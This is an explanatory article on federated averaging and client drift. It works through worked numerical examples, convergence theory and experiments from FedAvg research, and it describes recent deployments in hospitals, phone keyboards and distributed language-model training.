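# Federated averaging and its corrections for non-identical client data: FedAvg, FedProx, FedNova, SCAFFOLD and adaptive optimisers

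## What federated learning is and why clients' data differ

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. In each round, a server sends the current model to some or all of the clients, each trains it for a while on its own data, and the server combines the results into a new shared model. A client's update is the difference between its model after training and the shared model it received. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, by a Google team (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017), introduced the term with phones in mind. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) widened it to any set of clients that keep their raw data and send only narrow updates for immediate aggregation.

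Current users of federated learning include cancer centres and makers of phone software. Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in Seattle, is running eight pilot projects with three other American centres. In its own project, on bone metastases, each centre will train on about 70% of its de-identified records behind its own firewall, send back model weights, and hold the remaining 30% for validation. Dana-Farber, one of the partners, says the shared platform covers more than a million patients. The National Cancer Institute's page *Federated Learning* describes a second network, in which four centres are combining small add-on sets of weights for a medical language model to match patients with clinical trials. Xu and Zhang (2025) of Google reported in *Synthetic and federated* that every production language model in the Gboard keyboard trained on user data used federated learning with differential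 privacy, which adds noise to hide any one person's contribution. Google has since changed the method. In the system described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), phones upload encrypted training data, and the training happens in sealed hardware enclaves on the server instead of on the phones. Google still calls this federated learning, under a broader definition based on who controls the data.

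### Losses, gradients and local steps

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and x is the list of all of them. A loss function measures how badly the model does on an example. For a keyboard that predicts the next word, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word the user typed. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats this step, each time replacing x with x − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the step size, or learning rate.

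Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over the whole dataset for every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random sample, called a minibatch. The estimate is noisy but correct on average, and it takes far less computation. One full pass through the data is called an epoch, so a client with 600 examples and minibatches of 10 takes 60 steps per epoch. The steps a client takes between two communications with the server are called local steps.

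### The shared objective and the cost of reaching it

Suppose client i holds n_i examples and all the clients together hold n. The client's own loss, f_i(x), is the average loss over its n_i examples. Federated training looks for the x that minimises

f(x) = Σ_i p_i f_i(x), with p_i = n_i / n.

The weights p_i add up to one. With this choice, f(x) equals the average loss over the pooled dataset, which is what ordinary training would minimise if all the data were in one place. A hospital with 9,000 scans counts nine times as much as a hospital with 1,000. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) instead gives every client equal weight in the objective, which makes sense for a keyboard that should serve light typists as well as heavy ones. The operator has to choose the weights before judging any method, because a model that is right under one weighting can be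 biased under another.

When the clients are phones, f is somewhat idealised. Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* that the server does not know the number of clients or the total number of examples in advance. They treat clients as random draws from a population, and f as the expected loss over that population.

The gradient of f splits in the same way as f, into the sum of the clients' gradients, each multiplied by p_i. So the server could run ordinary gradient descent without seeing any data. It would send out x, collect each client's gradient at x, average them and take a step. But every step requires a full round of communication.

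Communication is slow on phones. McMahan and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 1 MB per second or less, and that each phone would take part in only a small number of rounds a day, while charging on unmetered wi-fi. One of their test models, a network that recognises handwritten digits, has 1,663,370 parameters. At four bytes each, that is about 6.7 MB, which takes nearly seven seconds to upload at 1 MB per second, not counting any wait for slower phones. Training is quick because each phone holds little data and has a fast processor; for many types of model, McMahan and colleagues call computation "essentially free" compared with communication. The number of rounds is a bigger problem than the time per upload. They cite a data-centre run on the same digits that took 50,000 SGD steps, which would mean 50,000 rounds at one step per round. Avent and colleagues put typical training on phones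 at 500 to 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days.

Federated averaging (FedAvg), the field's basic algorithm, has each client take K local steps before it reports to the server, which divides the communication per step by K. The case for local steps is strongest for phones and small models. Between institutions, either computation or communication may be the bottleneck, and Xu and Zhang note that training large language models on phones strains current systems. When clients hold different data, local steps also move each client towards the minimum of its own objective f_i rather than that of the overall objective f, a problem known as client drift.

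### Cross-device and cross-silo training

Most federated training takes one of two forms. Cross-device training uses a very large number of phones or other small devices, each of which rarely takes part. Cross-silo training uses a few institutions that take part in most rounds. The figures below are typical values from Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | Up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
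| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | Most or all |
| Availability | A fraction at any time; 5% or more of participants drop out of a round | Almost always available |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular client | The server knows each client |
| Memory between rounds | None | Clients can store what they need |
| Usual bottleneck | Communication | Computation or communication |

The boundaries are loose (Wang and colleagues describe cross-silo projects with hundreds of clients), but the difference in participation is large. In Google's earlier system, where phones did train locally, Daly and colleagues followed a Japanese keyboard model through 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never completed any.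 Phones were more likely to be chosen if they were available often or when few others were, so the training sample was skewed relative to the population, which even perfect averaging of the updates would not correct.

Some corrections for client drift need each client to keep information from one round it joins to the next, which limits where an operator can use them. SCAFFOLD stores a gradient estimate on each client, called its control variate, and uses it to correct the client's later local steps. A hospital that joins every round always has a recent estimate, but a phone usually has an old one or none. In an English Gboard run on the earlier system, a phone could take part in at most 8 of 5,000 rounds, with at least 561 rounds between turns. Part of that gap came from Google's rule that a phone could contribute only once in six days. But Wang and colleagues expect many rounds between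 turns in any large population, and they expect the outdated estimates to harm convergence. Reddi and colleagues accordingly call SCAFFOLD incompatible with cross-device training.

Other corrections do not require clients to store information between rounds. An adaptive server optimiser keeps its state on the server and uses only the current round's update from each client. FedProx penalises the distance between a client's model and the shared model, which the client receives at the start of the round and can delete afterwards.

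### How clients' data differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Randomly dividing all the examples among clients would make each f_i an unbiased estimate of f, and local training would move the clients' models in roughly the same direction. Real clients produce their own data, so their distributions differ and the data are non-IID, or heterogeneous.

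A model with one parameter shows the consequence. Two hospitals with equal weight have losses f_1(x) = x²/2 and f_2(x) = 3(x − 4)²/2. Training alone, each hospital would stop at the minimum of its own loss, which is x = 0 for the first and x = 4 for the second, while f has its minimum at x = 3.

Avent and colleagues classify the differences between clients' data using P_i, the distribution that client i's examples come from. Each example has an input and a label, the answer that the model should give. The joint distribution can be factored as P_i(label | input) × P_i(input) or as P_i(input | label) × P_i(label), and any of these factors can differ between clients.

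- Labels can occur in different proportions. On a keyboard that suggests emoji, one group of users is fond of symbols that another group never touches.
- Inputs can differ while the relation from input to label stays the same. Two people who write the same word by hand on a screen differ in slant and stroke width, and two hospitals' scanners can show the same kind of tumour at different contrast.
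- The relation between input and label can itself differ. After the same opening words, the word that comes next varies with the person and the region.
- Datasets can differ in size. A large hospital may hold a hundred times as many scans as a rural clinic.

The remedy depends on how the clients' data differ. If only the inputs differ, one model that learns the shared relation between inputs and outputs can in principle serve every client. If that relation differs, the same input has different correct outputs for different clients, and a single model with no information about which client it is serving can only fit a compromise. Corrections for client drift bring training closer to the minimum of f, but they don't remove this compromise because it is part of f itself. For such cases, Avent and colleagues suggest personalisation, which gives each client a somewhat different model.

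The size of a client's dataset determines its weight p_i and, if every client trains for the same number of epochs, how many local steps it takes in a round. With minibatches of 10, a client with 600 examples takes 60 local steps per epoch and a client with 6,000 takes 600, so the larger client's model can move further from the shared one.

The mix of client data also changes with the time of day. Phones tend to be idle, charging and on wi-fi at night, local time, so the clients available at any moment come disproportionately from certain longitudes. McMahan and colleagues give the example of American and British English speakers, who plug in their phones at different times, so the server receives updates from the two groups alternately instead of mixed together.

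Real datasets probably combine all these effects, in proportions that nobody has measured well. Most experiments imitate only the first. Researchers divide an ordinary labelled image dataset among simulated clients by label, and in the extreme case each client holds a single class. An adjustable version draws each client's label proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. Clients are nearly identical when α is large and have one label each when α is close to zero. Wang and colleagues recommend these artificial splits for studying how an algorithm responds to heterogeneity, but caution that the splits need not resemble real federated data. If a method outperforms others on an extreme label split, that is therefore weak evidence that it will do so for hospitals that differ mainly in their scanners.

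### What the server cannot inspect

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model by manipulating client data or updates. One possible result is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally except on inputs the attacker chose.

In federated training, the server cannot inspect the data behind an update, and often it cannot inspect the update either. Updates can leak private data. McMahan and colleagues observe that for a simple model whose inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words a user has typed. Some systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates. According to an article in ACM Queue, this makes it difficult to audit the training or to verify that nobody has tampered with the model. Even when the server can see an odd update, it cannot check the client's data to find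 out whether the update came from an attacker or from an honest hospital with unusual patients.

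## Running a round of federated averaging

FedAvg combines SGD on each client with a weighted average on the server. McMahan and colleagues define a round as follows, where N is the total number of clients.

1. The server picks S clients at random, where S is a fraction C of N and at least one.
2. It sends each of them the current shared model x.
3. Client i copies x into a local model y_i and divides its n_i examples into minibatches of size B. For each minibatch it takes one step, y_i ← y_i − η_l g, where g is the gradient of the minibatch loss at y_i and η_l is the client step size. It goes through its data E times, which makes K_i = E n_i / B local steps.
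4. The client returns y_i.
5. The server replaces x with the average of the returned models, weighted by data: x ← Σ n_i y_i / Σ n_i, with both sums over the S sampled clients.

McMahan and colleagues' published pseudo-code divides by the number of examples on all N clients, which is correct only if every client takes part. An implementation that copied it while sampling a tenth of the clients would shrink every parameter to about a tenth of its value each round. Wang and colleagues give the corrected weights used above. They also have clients return the update Δ_i = y_i − x instead of the model, and the server adds the weighted average of the updates to x. This gives the same result as averaging the models, unless the server scales the average update by a step size, as some later methods do.

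### One local step is gradient descent

Suppose every client takes part, treats its whole dataset as one minibatch (written B = ∞) and makes one pass, so that it takes a single step. The new shared model is then

Σ p_i (x − η_l ∇f_i(x)) = x − η_l Σ p_i ∇f_i(x) = x − η_l ∇f(x),

because the weights p_i add up to one. This is ordinary gradient descent on f, with the gradient computed in pieces. McMahan and colleagues call it FedSGD, and use it with sampled clients as their baseline.

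FedAvg adds only extra local steps. From the second step on, each client computes its gradient at its own y_i, so the average may no longer match a step on f. At the other extreme, each client trains to its own minimum and the server averages once. McMahan and colleagues cite theory showing that in the worst case this one-shot average is no better than a model from a single client, even with IID data and convex (bowl-shaped) losses. Other researchers had already averaged locally trained models repeatedly, but in clusters of at most 16 machines and without unbalanced or non-IID data.

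Suppose two clients have losses (x − 1)²/2 and (x − 5)²/2 and hold 100 and 300 examples. Their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so f has its minimum at 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4. The gradient of (x − b)²/2 is x − b, so with a step size of 0.1 each local step moves x a tenth of the way from its current value to the client's own minimum b.

Starting from x = 0, one full-batch step takes the clients to 0.1 and 0.5, and the server's average is 0.4. Five steps take them to about 0.41 and 2.05, and the average is about 1.64. In general, K steps from x take client i to b_i + 0.9^K (x − b_i), and the average is

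4 + 0.9^K (x − 4),

which is exactly where K steps of gradient descent on f would have ended. Getting within 0.01 of the optimum takes 57 rounds with one local step per round and 12 rounds with five.

Federated averaging converges to the minimum of the global loss here, even though the clients' minima are far apart. Both losses have the same curvature (a second derivative of 1), so each local step closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the client's own minimum, and both clients take the same number of steps. Real clients rarely match in curvature or in number of steps.

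### Why averaging neural networks works at all

When a loss is convex, averaging the parameters of two models gives a model whose loss is no higher than the average of their losses. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging their parameters could produce an arbitrarily bad model.

McMahan et al. tested parameter averaging on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They drew two non-overlapping random samples of 600 images and trained a network with 199,210 parameters on each. Each network took 240 steps with minibatches of 50 and a step size of 0.1, which is roughly when it begins to overfit its sample. They computed the loss on the full training set for 50 mixtures of the two networks' parameters, θw + (1 − θ)w′, with θ running from −0.2 to 1.2. When the networks started from different random parameters, mixtures near the midpoint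 had a far higher loss than either network. When both started from the same random parameters, the plain average had a significantly lower loss than the better of the two.

The likely explanation is that the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. A network with two hidden neurons can compute |z| as max(0, z) + max(0, −z), with input weights 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons changes the input weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. If a server averages the two networks, both input weights become 0 and the output is always 0. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) supports this explanation. After an algorithm had reordered the neurons of one independently trained network to match another, the loss no longer rose on the straight line between them. *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) also says that neuron order is believed to be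 the main cause of the barrier.

FedAvg mostly avoids averaging neurons that have different roles, because every client starts each round from the same global model x. If two hospitals each train a model from scratch, averaging the two is unlikely to produce a useful model. Wang and colleagues describe methods that match neurons before averaging. One of them, FedMA, matches and freezes one layer at a time while the clients continue training the layers above.

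Both samples in the MNIST test were IID, so the test is only weak evidence about clients whose data differ. McMahan and colleagues ran full federated training to test that case.

### How many rounds FedAvg saved

The main MNIST experiments in "Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" divided images of handwritten digits among 100 clients, with 600 images each, and ten clients took part in each round. In the IID version, the images were shuffled first. In the non-IID version, they were sorted by digit and cut into 200 blocks of 300, and each client received two blocks, so most clients had images of only two digits. The experiments trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of model suited to images, and measured how many rounds it took to reach 99% accuracy on test images.

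The second task was to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Each of 1,146 speaking roles was a client, with the first 80% of its lines used for training and the rest for testing. Some roles had far more lines than others. For comparison, McMahan and colleagues also divided the text evenly and at random among 1,146 clients. The target accuracy was 54%.

| Task | E | B | Average local steps per round | Rounds, IID | Rounds, non-IID |
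|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (FedSGD) | 1 | ∞ | 1 | 626 | 483 |
| Digits | 5 | ∞ | 5 | 179 | 1,000 |
| Digits | 1 | 50 | 12 | 65 | 600 |
| Digits | 20 | ∞ | 20 | 234 | 672 |
| Digits | 1 | 10 | 60 | 34 | 350 |
| Digits | 5 | 50 | 60 | 29 | 334 |
| Digits | 20 | 10 | 1,200 | 18 | 173 |
| Shakespeare (FedSGD) | 1 | ∞ | 1 | 2,488 | 3,906 |
| Shakespeare | 1 | 10 | 7.4 | 460 | 164 |
| Shakespeare | 5 | 50 | 7.4 | 401 | 152 |
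| Shakespeare | 5 | 10 | 37.1 | 192 | 41 |

On IID digits, every FedAvg setting needed fewer rounds than FedSGD, and the best reduced the number by a factor of 35. With two digits per client, the best setting reduced it by a factor of only 2.8, and three settings needed more rounds than FedSGD, because clients with different data move the model in different directions. McMahan and colleagues still took the result as strong evidence that FedAvg is robust, since they had thought that averaging models trained on different pairs of digits might diverge.

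On IID digits, FedAvg's best setting saved computation as well as communication, making 18 × 20 = 360 passes over each participating client's data, against 626 for FedSGD. On the two-digit split, it increased computation, making 3,460 passes against 483. The reduced communication is worth this extra computation on a phone that is charging anyway, but not for a hospital that pays for its GPU time.

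On the Shakespeare data, federated averaging had an easier time with the natural split than with the random (IID) one. It cut the number of rounds from 3,906 to 41 on the natural split, a factor of 95, compared with a factor of 13 on the IID split. McMahan and colleagues conjecture that long local training was especially valuable because a few roles had large datasets. The lines of two characters in a play probably also have more in common than the images on a client with only sevens and a client with only threes.

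All these counts are best cases. For each setting, McMahan and colleagues typically tried 11 to 13 step sizes and kept the one that did best on the central test set. A real project seldom has such a test set and may not be able to repeat training a dozen times.

FedAvg also saved many rounds in two other tests. The first used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with IID data across clients. FedAvg reached 85% accuracy in 2,000 rounds, while FedSGD never reached that accuracy. Ordinary SGD on the pooled data took 99,000 steps, each of which would be a round in a federated system. The second test, which most closely resembled training on phones, used ten million social-media posts from more than 500,000 authors. Each author was a client, and 200 clients took part in each round. FedAvg took 35 rounds to reach the next-word prediction accuracy that FedSGD reached in 820.

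### When clients train for too long

If a client trains long enough on a convex loss, it reaches its own minimum wherever it started. It then returns the same model every round, so further rounds change nothing. In the two-client example, the clients would return 1 and 5 every round. Their average is the optimum in that case, but it generally would not be if the two losses had unequal curvatures.

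McMahan and colleagues tested for this effect by raising E on the Shakespeare task with the step size fixed at 1.47. With very many local epochs, training levelled off early or diverged. The MNIST CNN showed no significant slowdown, and on the social-media posts five epochs did slightly worse than one. The smaller digit network from the averaging test, trained on the two-digit split with minibatches of 10, needed 497 rounds with ten local epochs and 738 with twenty. The limit evidently depends on the model and the data, so an operator has to find it by trial. McMahan and colleagues suggest reducing the local work as training goes on, much as one reduces a step size.

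### What each setting trades off

A larger client fraction C makes the average less noisy but uses more client time. With the smaller network on the two-digit split (E = 1, B = 10), training took 3,275 rounds with one client per round, 664 with ten and 380 with all 100. Clients therefore trained locally 3,275, 6,640 and 38,000 times in total. Ten clients per round (C = 0.1) was a reasonable compromise in this case, and McMahan and colleagues used that fraction for most of their other experiments.

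Production systems that add privacy noise have a reason to use many more clients per round. Daly and colleagues, whose keyboard models use 6,500 devices per round, calculate that for the same total number of client turns, using more clients per round usually improves the signal-to-noise ratio. They also note that the gain in convergence per round shrinks as the number of clients grows.

Increasing the number of local epochs E reduces the number of rounds but adds computation on the clients, and it lets each client's model move further from the shared model. Wang and colleagues measured the computation on landmark photographs grouped by the Wikipedia contributor who took them. Both algorithms they tested had to process many more examples to reach similar accuracy with 16 epochs per round than with two. On CIFAR-10 divided among ten clients, the number of examples was about the same for both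 settings, possibly because those clients' data were more alike.

Reducing the minibatch size B adds local steps with less computation than raising E. In the digits experiment, E = 1 with B = 10 and E = 5 with B = 50 both give 60 steps per round. They took almost the same number of rounds (34 and 29 on IID data, 350 and 334 on non-IID data), but the first did a fifth of the gradient work per round. McMahan and colleagues therefore advise tuning B first, and lowering it as long as the minibatches still keep the client's processor busy.

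The client step size η_l and the number of local steps determine how far a client's model can move in a round. A larger step size speeds up early training, but it makes the steps noisier and, when the clients' data differ, lets their models move further apart. McMahan and colleagues found that the best step size varied little between the settings they tested. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that FedAvg needs a decaying step size to guarantee that it reaches a point where the gradient of f is zero.

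### Models trained this way in 2025 and 2026

The round counts above are now out of date. McMahan and colleagues' largest network had about five million parameters, and their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was well below the best at the time, which was 96.5%. The basic procedure of local training followed by averaging is still in use.

Some hospitals run FedAvg almost unchanged. *A Model-Driven Engineering Approach to AI-Powered Healthcare Platforms* (2025) describes software that ran standard FedAvg in synchronous rounds across several clinical centres. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), a Dutch and a German centre trained a model to outline children's organs on radiotherapy planning scans. Firewalls blocked a direct connection, so the centres exchanged model weights through a cloud storage folder. Other projects have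 moved away from a single shared model. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) reports results from a federated method that personalises the model for each centre. With this method, 24 of 25 centres in England got better predictions than from training on their own data alone.

Google also still trains its keyboard models in rounds, but now does so inside server enclaves. The models remain small; by September 2026, Daly and colleagues had trained models of up to 10 million parameters on the new system.

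The largest models trained this way come from a different field, the training of language models across separate groups of processors with slow links between them. DiLoCo is a method for doing this, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces it directly to FedAvg. Each group takes many local steps, usually with AdamW, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter. The groups then average their updates and typically apply momentum to the result. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version from Google that merges the groups' work once a minimum number have reported and a short grace period for the others has passed, so that one failed machine does not stop the rest.

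Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a relative of DiLoCo to train a language model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Each round, participants took 30 local steps and shared heavily compressed updates. The average of about 17 updates was applied to the model, at full size for most of the run, as in FedAvg. A round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text.

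In that run, though, the organisers assigned each participant a portion of the same prepared text collection. The result is good evidence that local steps and averaging work for very large models when the clients' data are similar, but much weaker evidence that they work for hospitals or phones, where nobody can choose which data each client holds.

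## Recognising and measuring client drift

Client drift is the movement of local steps towards each client's own minimum. In the earlier example with minima at 1 and 5, it did not stop FedAvg from reaching the global minimum, because both losses had the same curvature. When the curvatures differ, FedAvg with a constant step size converges to a point away from the global minimum.

### Two losses with different curvatures

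Suppose two clients have equal weight and the losses

f_1(x) = x²/2 and f_2(x) = 5(x − 1)²/2.

The two clients' quadratic losses have minima at 0 and 1 and curvatures 1 and 5. Their gradients are x and 5(x − 1), so the average loss f has gradient 3x − 2.5 and its minimum at x ≈ 0.833. This is close to the second client's minimum because that client's loss rises five times as steeply from its minimum.

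With a step size of 0.1, each local step multiplies the first client's distance from its minimum by 0.9 and the second client's by 0.5. After K steps from the shared model x, the clients hold 0.9^K x and 1 + 0.5^K (x − 1). The shared model stops moving when the average of the two equals x, which happens at

x = (1 − 0.5^K) / [(1 − 0.9^K) + (1 − 0.5^K)].

| Local steps K | FedAvg settles at | Distance from the optimum | Rounds from x = 0 to within 0.01 of that point |
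|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.798 | 0.035 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.703 | 0.130 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.605 | 0.228 | 3 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.333 | 1 |

More local steps make training converge sooner, but to a point further from the optimum. The average loss is 0.375 at x = 0.5, the plain mean of the two minima, and 0.208 at the optimum.

A round that starts at the optimum shows why. The clients' gradients are 0.833 and −0.833, so their first local steps cancel and the average doesn't change. But the second client's gradient halves with every step, while the first client's falls by only a tenth. After five steps the first client has moved 0.341 to the left and the second only 0.161 to the right, so the average has fallen from 0.833 to 0.743. A client with a steep loss soon gets close to its minimum and stops moving much, while a client with a shallow loss continues towards its own.

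Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, give the general formula for quadratic losses and exact gradients. Let client i have its minimum at x_i* and the Hessian A_i, which is the matrix of second derivatives and describes the curvature in every direction. With client weights p_i included, FedAvg settles at

x_∞ = (Σ p_i C_i)⁻¹ Σ p_i C_i x_i*, where C_i = I − (I − η_l A_i)^K.

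Replacing C_i with A_i in the same expression gives the true minimum of f. With K = 1, C_i equals η_l A_i, the step size cancels, and the two points coincide. With many steps of a fixed size, every C_i approaches the identity I, so curvature no longer affects the result, which becomes the weighted mean of the client minima. The server's step size does not appear in the formula, so it changes how fast training converges but not the point it converges to.

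Smaller local steps change the end point. When η_l K is small, C_i is close to η_l K A_i and most of the bias disappears. With K = 10 in the example, reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the end point from 0.605 to 0.808, and reducing it to 0.001 moves it to 0.831. But settling then takes 16 and 148 rounds respectively, instead of 3. Ten local steps of size 0.01 are therefore worse than a single step of size 0.1, with which FedAvg settles in 13 rounds and has no bias.

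For losses that are not quadratic, Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, derive an approximation that holds when η_l K is small and the losses are smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere). With N equally weighted clients and exact gradients,

x_∞ − x* ≈ (η_l (K − 1) / 2) · A⁻¹ · (1/N) Σ (A_i − A) ∇f_i(x*),

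where x* is the minimum of f, and A_i and A are the Hessians of f_i and f at x*. The bias needs three things at once: more than one local step, clients whose curvatures differ, and clients whose gradients at the optimum are not zero. For K = 10 and a step size of 0.01, the formula puts the example's end point 0.025 below the optimum, and the exact figure is 0.026.

An operator might hope that some clever combination of K and η_l gives fast convergence without the bias. Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, proves that for quadratic losses there is a limit. Let μ and L be the smallest and largest curvatures that any client's loss can have. Let χ be the fraction of the way to its minimum that the steepest loss covers in a round, divided by the fraction that the shallowest loss covers. A χ near 1 allows training to settle in very few rounds, while χ = L/μ corresponds to ordinary gradient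 descent. For a given χ, the smallest worst-case error that any such scheme can guarantee is

(L − μχ) / (2μL√χ)

multiplied by the root-mean-square size of the client gradients at the optimum. The example has μ = 1 and L = 5, and with five local steps χ is 0.969/0.410, or about 2.4. The formula then gives 0.143, not far above the actual error of 0.130. With unlimited local steps both are 0.333. Local gradient descent with small enough steps already attains this limit, and so does FedProx's penalty on distance from the shared model, so neither can improve on the other by this measure. The limit does not apply to methods that carry information from round to round, such as SCAFFOLD's control variates.

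### Measuring how much clients differ

Most convergence theory for FedAvg describes the clients with one or two numbers. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020), in *SCAFFOLD*, define two measures. Gradient dissimilarity is a pair of constants, G ≥ 0 and B ≥ 1, such that at every x

(1/N) Σ ‖∇f_i(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇f(x)‖².

At the optimum the gradient of f is zero, so G alone must bound the disagreement that remains between clients. B allows more disagreement where the gradient of f is large. Identical clients have G = 0 and B = 1. In the example, G must be at least 0.833, the size of each client's gradient at the optimum.

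Hessian dissimilarity is a constant δ such that, for every client and at every x,

‖∇²f_i(x) − ∇²f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The example's curvatures are 1 and 5 and their mean is 3, so δ = 2.

Neither number determines the other, and neither is enough to predict the bias by itself. With minima at 1 and 5 and equal curvatures, the client gradients at the optimum are 3 and −1, and their weighted root-mean-square size is 1.73. That is twice the value in the new example, yet FedAvg has no bias there because δ = 0. Conversely, clients with very different curvatures may share a minimum, and then they all stay there once they reach it, however large δ is.

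A shared minimum doesn't guarantee fast training, though. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues describe two clients training a model with two parameters, where each client's loss depends on a different parameter, so each client updates only that one. Even if both clients train to completion, plain averaging closes only half the remaining distance to the minimum in each round. Doubling the average update at the server would solve this case in one round, but they also construct clients with a shared minimum for which no pair of client and server step sizes gives fast convergence.

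Hessian dissimilarity can also miss drift, because it compares the clients' curvatures at the same x, whereas clients are at different points during local training. In *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026) build clients from one common function that is half as curved to the left of zero as to the right, and add opposite slopes to it. The clients' curvatures agree wherever they are compared, but the slopes push some clients to the shallow side and others to the steep side, so their average shifts in every round. The curvature of a neural network's loss also varies from point to point, so a small δ is probably weaker evidence of low drift for neural networks than for a linear model.

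Patel, Glasgow and colleagues show that in linear regression, the clients' Hessians differ when their inputs have different distributions, and their minima differ when the relation from input to label differs. FedAvg's bias is small if either difference is small. Under this model, FedAvg would have little bias across hospitals that used different scanners but shared one true relation between image and diagnosis, or across hospitals with the same mix of inputs but different relations. The bias becomes large when the hospitals differ in both ways.

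### What the convergence bounds contain

Karimireddy and colleagues also calculate how many rounds FedAvg needs. Let e be the largest acceptable gap between f at the final model and f at its minimum, and σ² the variance of one client's minibatch gradients. For strongly convex losses, with S of N clients sampled per round, the number of rounds is at most of the order of

σ²/(μKSe) + (1 − S/N) G²/(μSe) + √L G/(μ√e) + B²L/μ,

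leaving out constants and logarithms. Each term has its own cause.

| Term | Cause | If all clients take part | If gradients are exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ²/(μKSe) | Minibatch noise | Remains | Disappears |
| (1 − S/N) G²/(μSe) | Client sampling | Disappears | Remains |
| √L G/(μ√e) | Client drift | Remains | Remains |
| B²L/μ | Distance still to travel, as in any gradient descent | Remains | Remains |

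More local steps reduce only the first term. If minibatch noise is already low, the bound therefore promises nothing from a larger K.

The bound covers any target e, even though FedAvg with a fixed step size can settle at the wrong point, because the guarantee requires a small client step size. This must be at most of the order of 1/K, and smaller still when the server step size is large. The clients then cannot move far in a round, so drift adds rounds instead of producing a wrong answer. With a larger client step size, FedAvg settles in fewer rounds but at the wrong point.

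The drift term is not an artefact of a loose proof. Karimireddy and colleagues show that for any G and μ there are strongly convex client losses on which FedAvg, with at least two local steps, still has an error of at least the order of

G²/(μR²)

after R rounds, even with exact gradients and every client present. To make the error a hundred times smaller, the operator may need ten times as many rounds. Ordinary gradient descent on the same strongly convex losses needs only a fixed number of extra rounds for each hundredfold reduction, so for a strict enough target it overtakes FedAvg.

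Drift is a systematic error, so more accurate gradients and full participation do not remove it. In the example with curvatures 1 and 5, every client computed its gradient exactly and took part in every round, but the average still moved away from the optimum.

### Separating drift from noise

Client sampling and minibatches make the shared model fluctuate, which can look like drift on a graph of the loss. Suppose the server in the example picks one of the two clients in each round, with equal probability, and adopts its model. The expected result of a round is the same as if the server had averaged the two. With one local step per round, the model ends up fluctuating around 0.833 with a standard deviation of 0.12. With five, it fluctuates around 0.703 with a standard deviation of 0.32. Sampling causes the scatter, which also grows with K, but only drift moves the centre. Averaging the shared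 model over many late rounds would reduce the scatter but leave the centre at 0.703.

This holds only if the server samples clients fairly. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) gives an example with two clients of equal curvature and minima at 0 and 100, where the optimum is 50. For most combinations of client availability, FedAvg's expected result is far from 50. If the first client is present in 90% of rounds and the second independently in 10%, and the server averages whoever is present, the expected model settles at about 6. One local step per round would give the same result, so reducing K cannot correct this bias. Clients that take unequal numbers of local steps cause another bias, which FedNova addresses.

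Minibatch noise doesn't shift the centre when the losses are quadratic. For other losses, Mangold and colleagues show that it adds a second bias to the one from heterogeneity, and that this bias appears even with IID data. If a loss is steeper to the right of its minimum than to the left, noise pushes the model to both sides equally often, but the gradient brings it back faster from the right, so on average the model sits a little to the left of the minimum. If every client has this same loss, all their models are off in the same direction, and averaging more clients doesn't remove the bias.

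This second bias also appears in corrected methods. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* that SCAFFOLD removes the bias caused by heterogeneity but leaves a smaller bias, caused by minibatch noise, that does not shrink as the number of clients grows. *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* (2026) separates the part caused by ordinary local steps from the part added by SCAFFOLD's stored control variates.

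A group of hospitals can tell these effects apart by experiment. Sampling noise disappears if every hospital joins every round, and minibatch noise and its bias also disappear if each hospital then uses its full dataset for every gradient. Any remaining error that grows with K comes from drift. Operators of phone networks cannot run this test in production, but they can run it on simulated clients.

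### Why drift often does less harm than the bounds suggest

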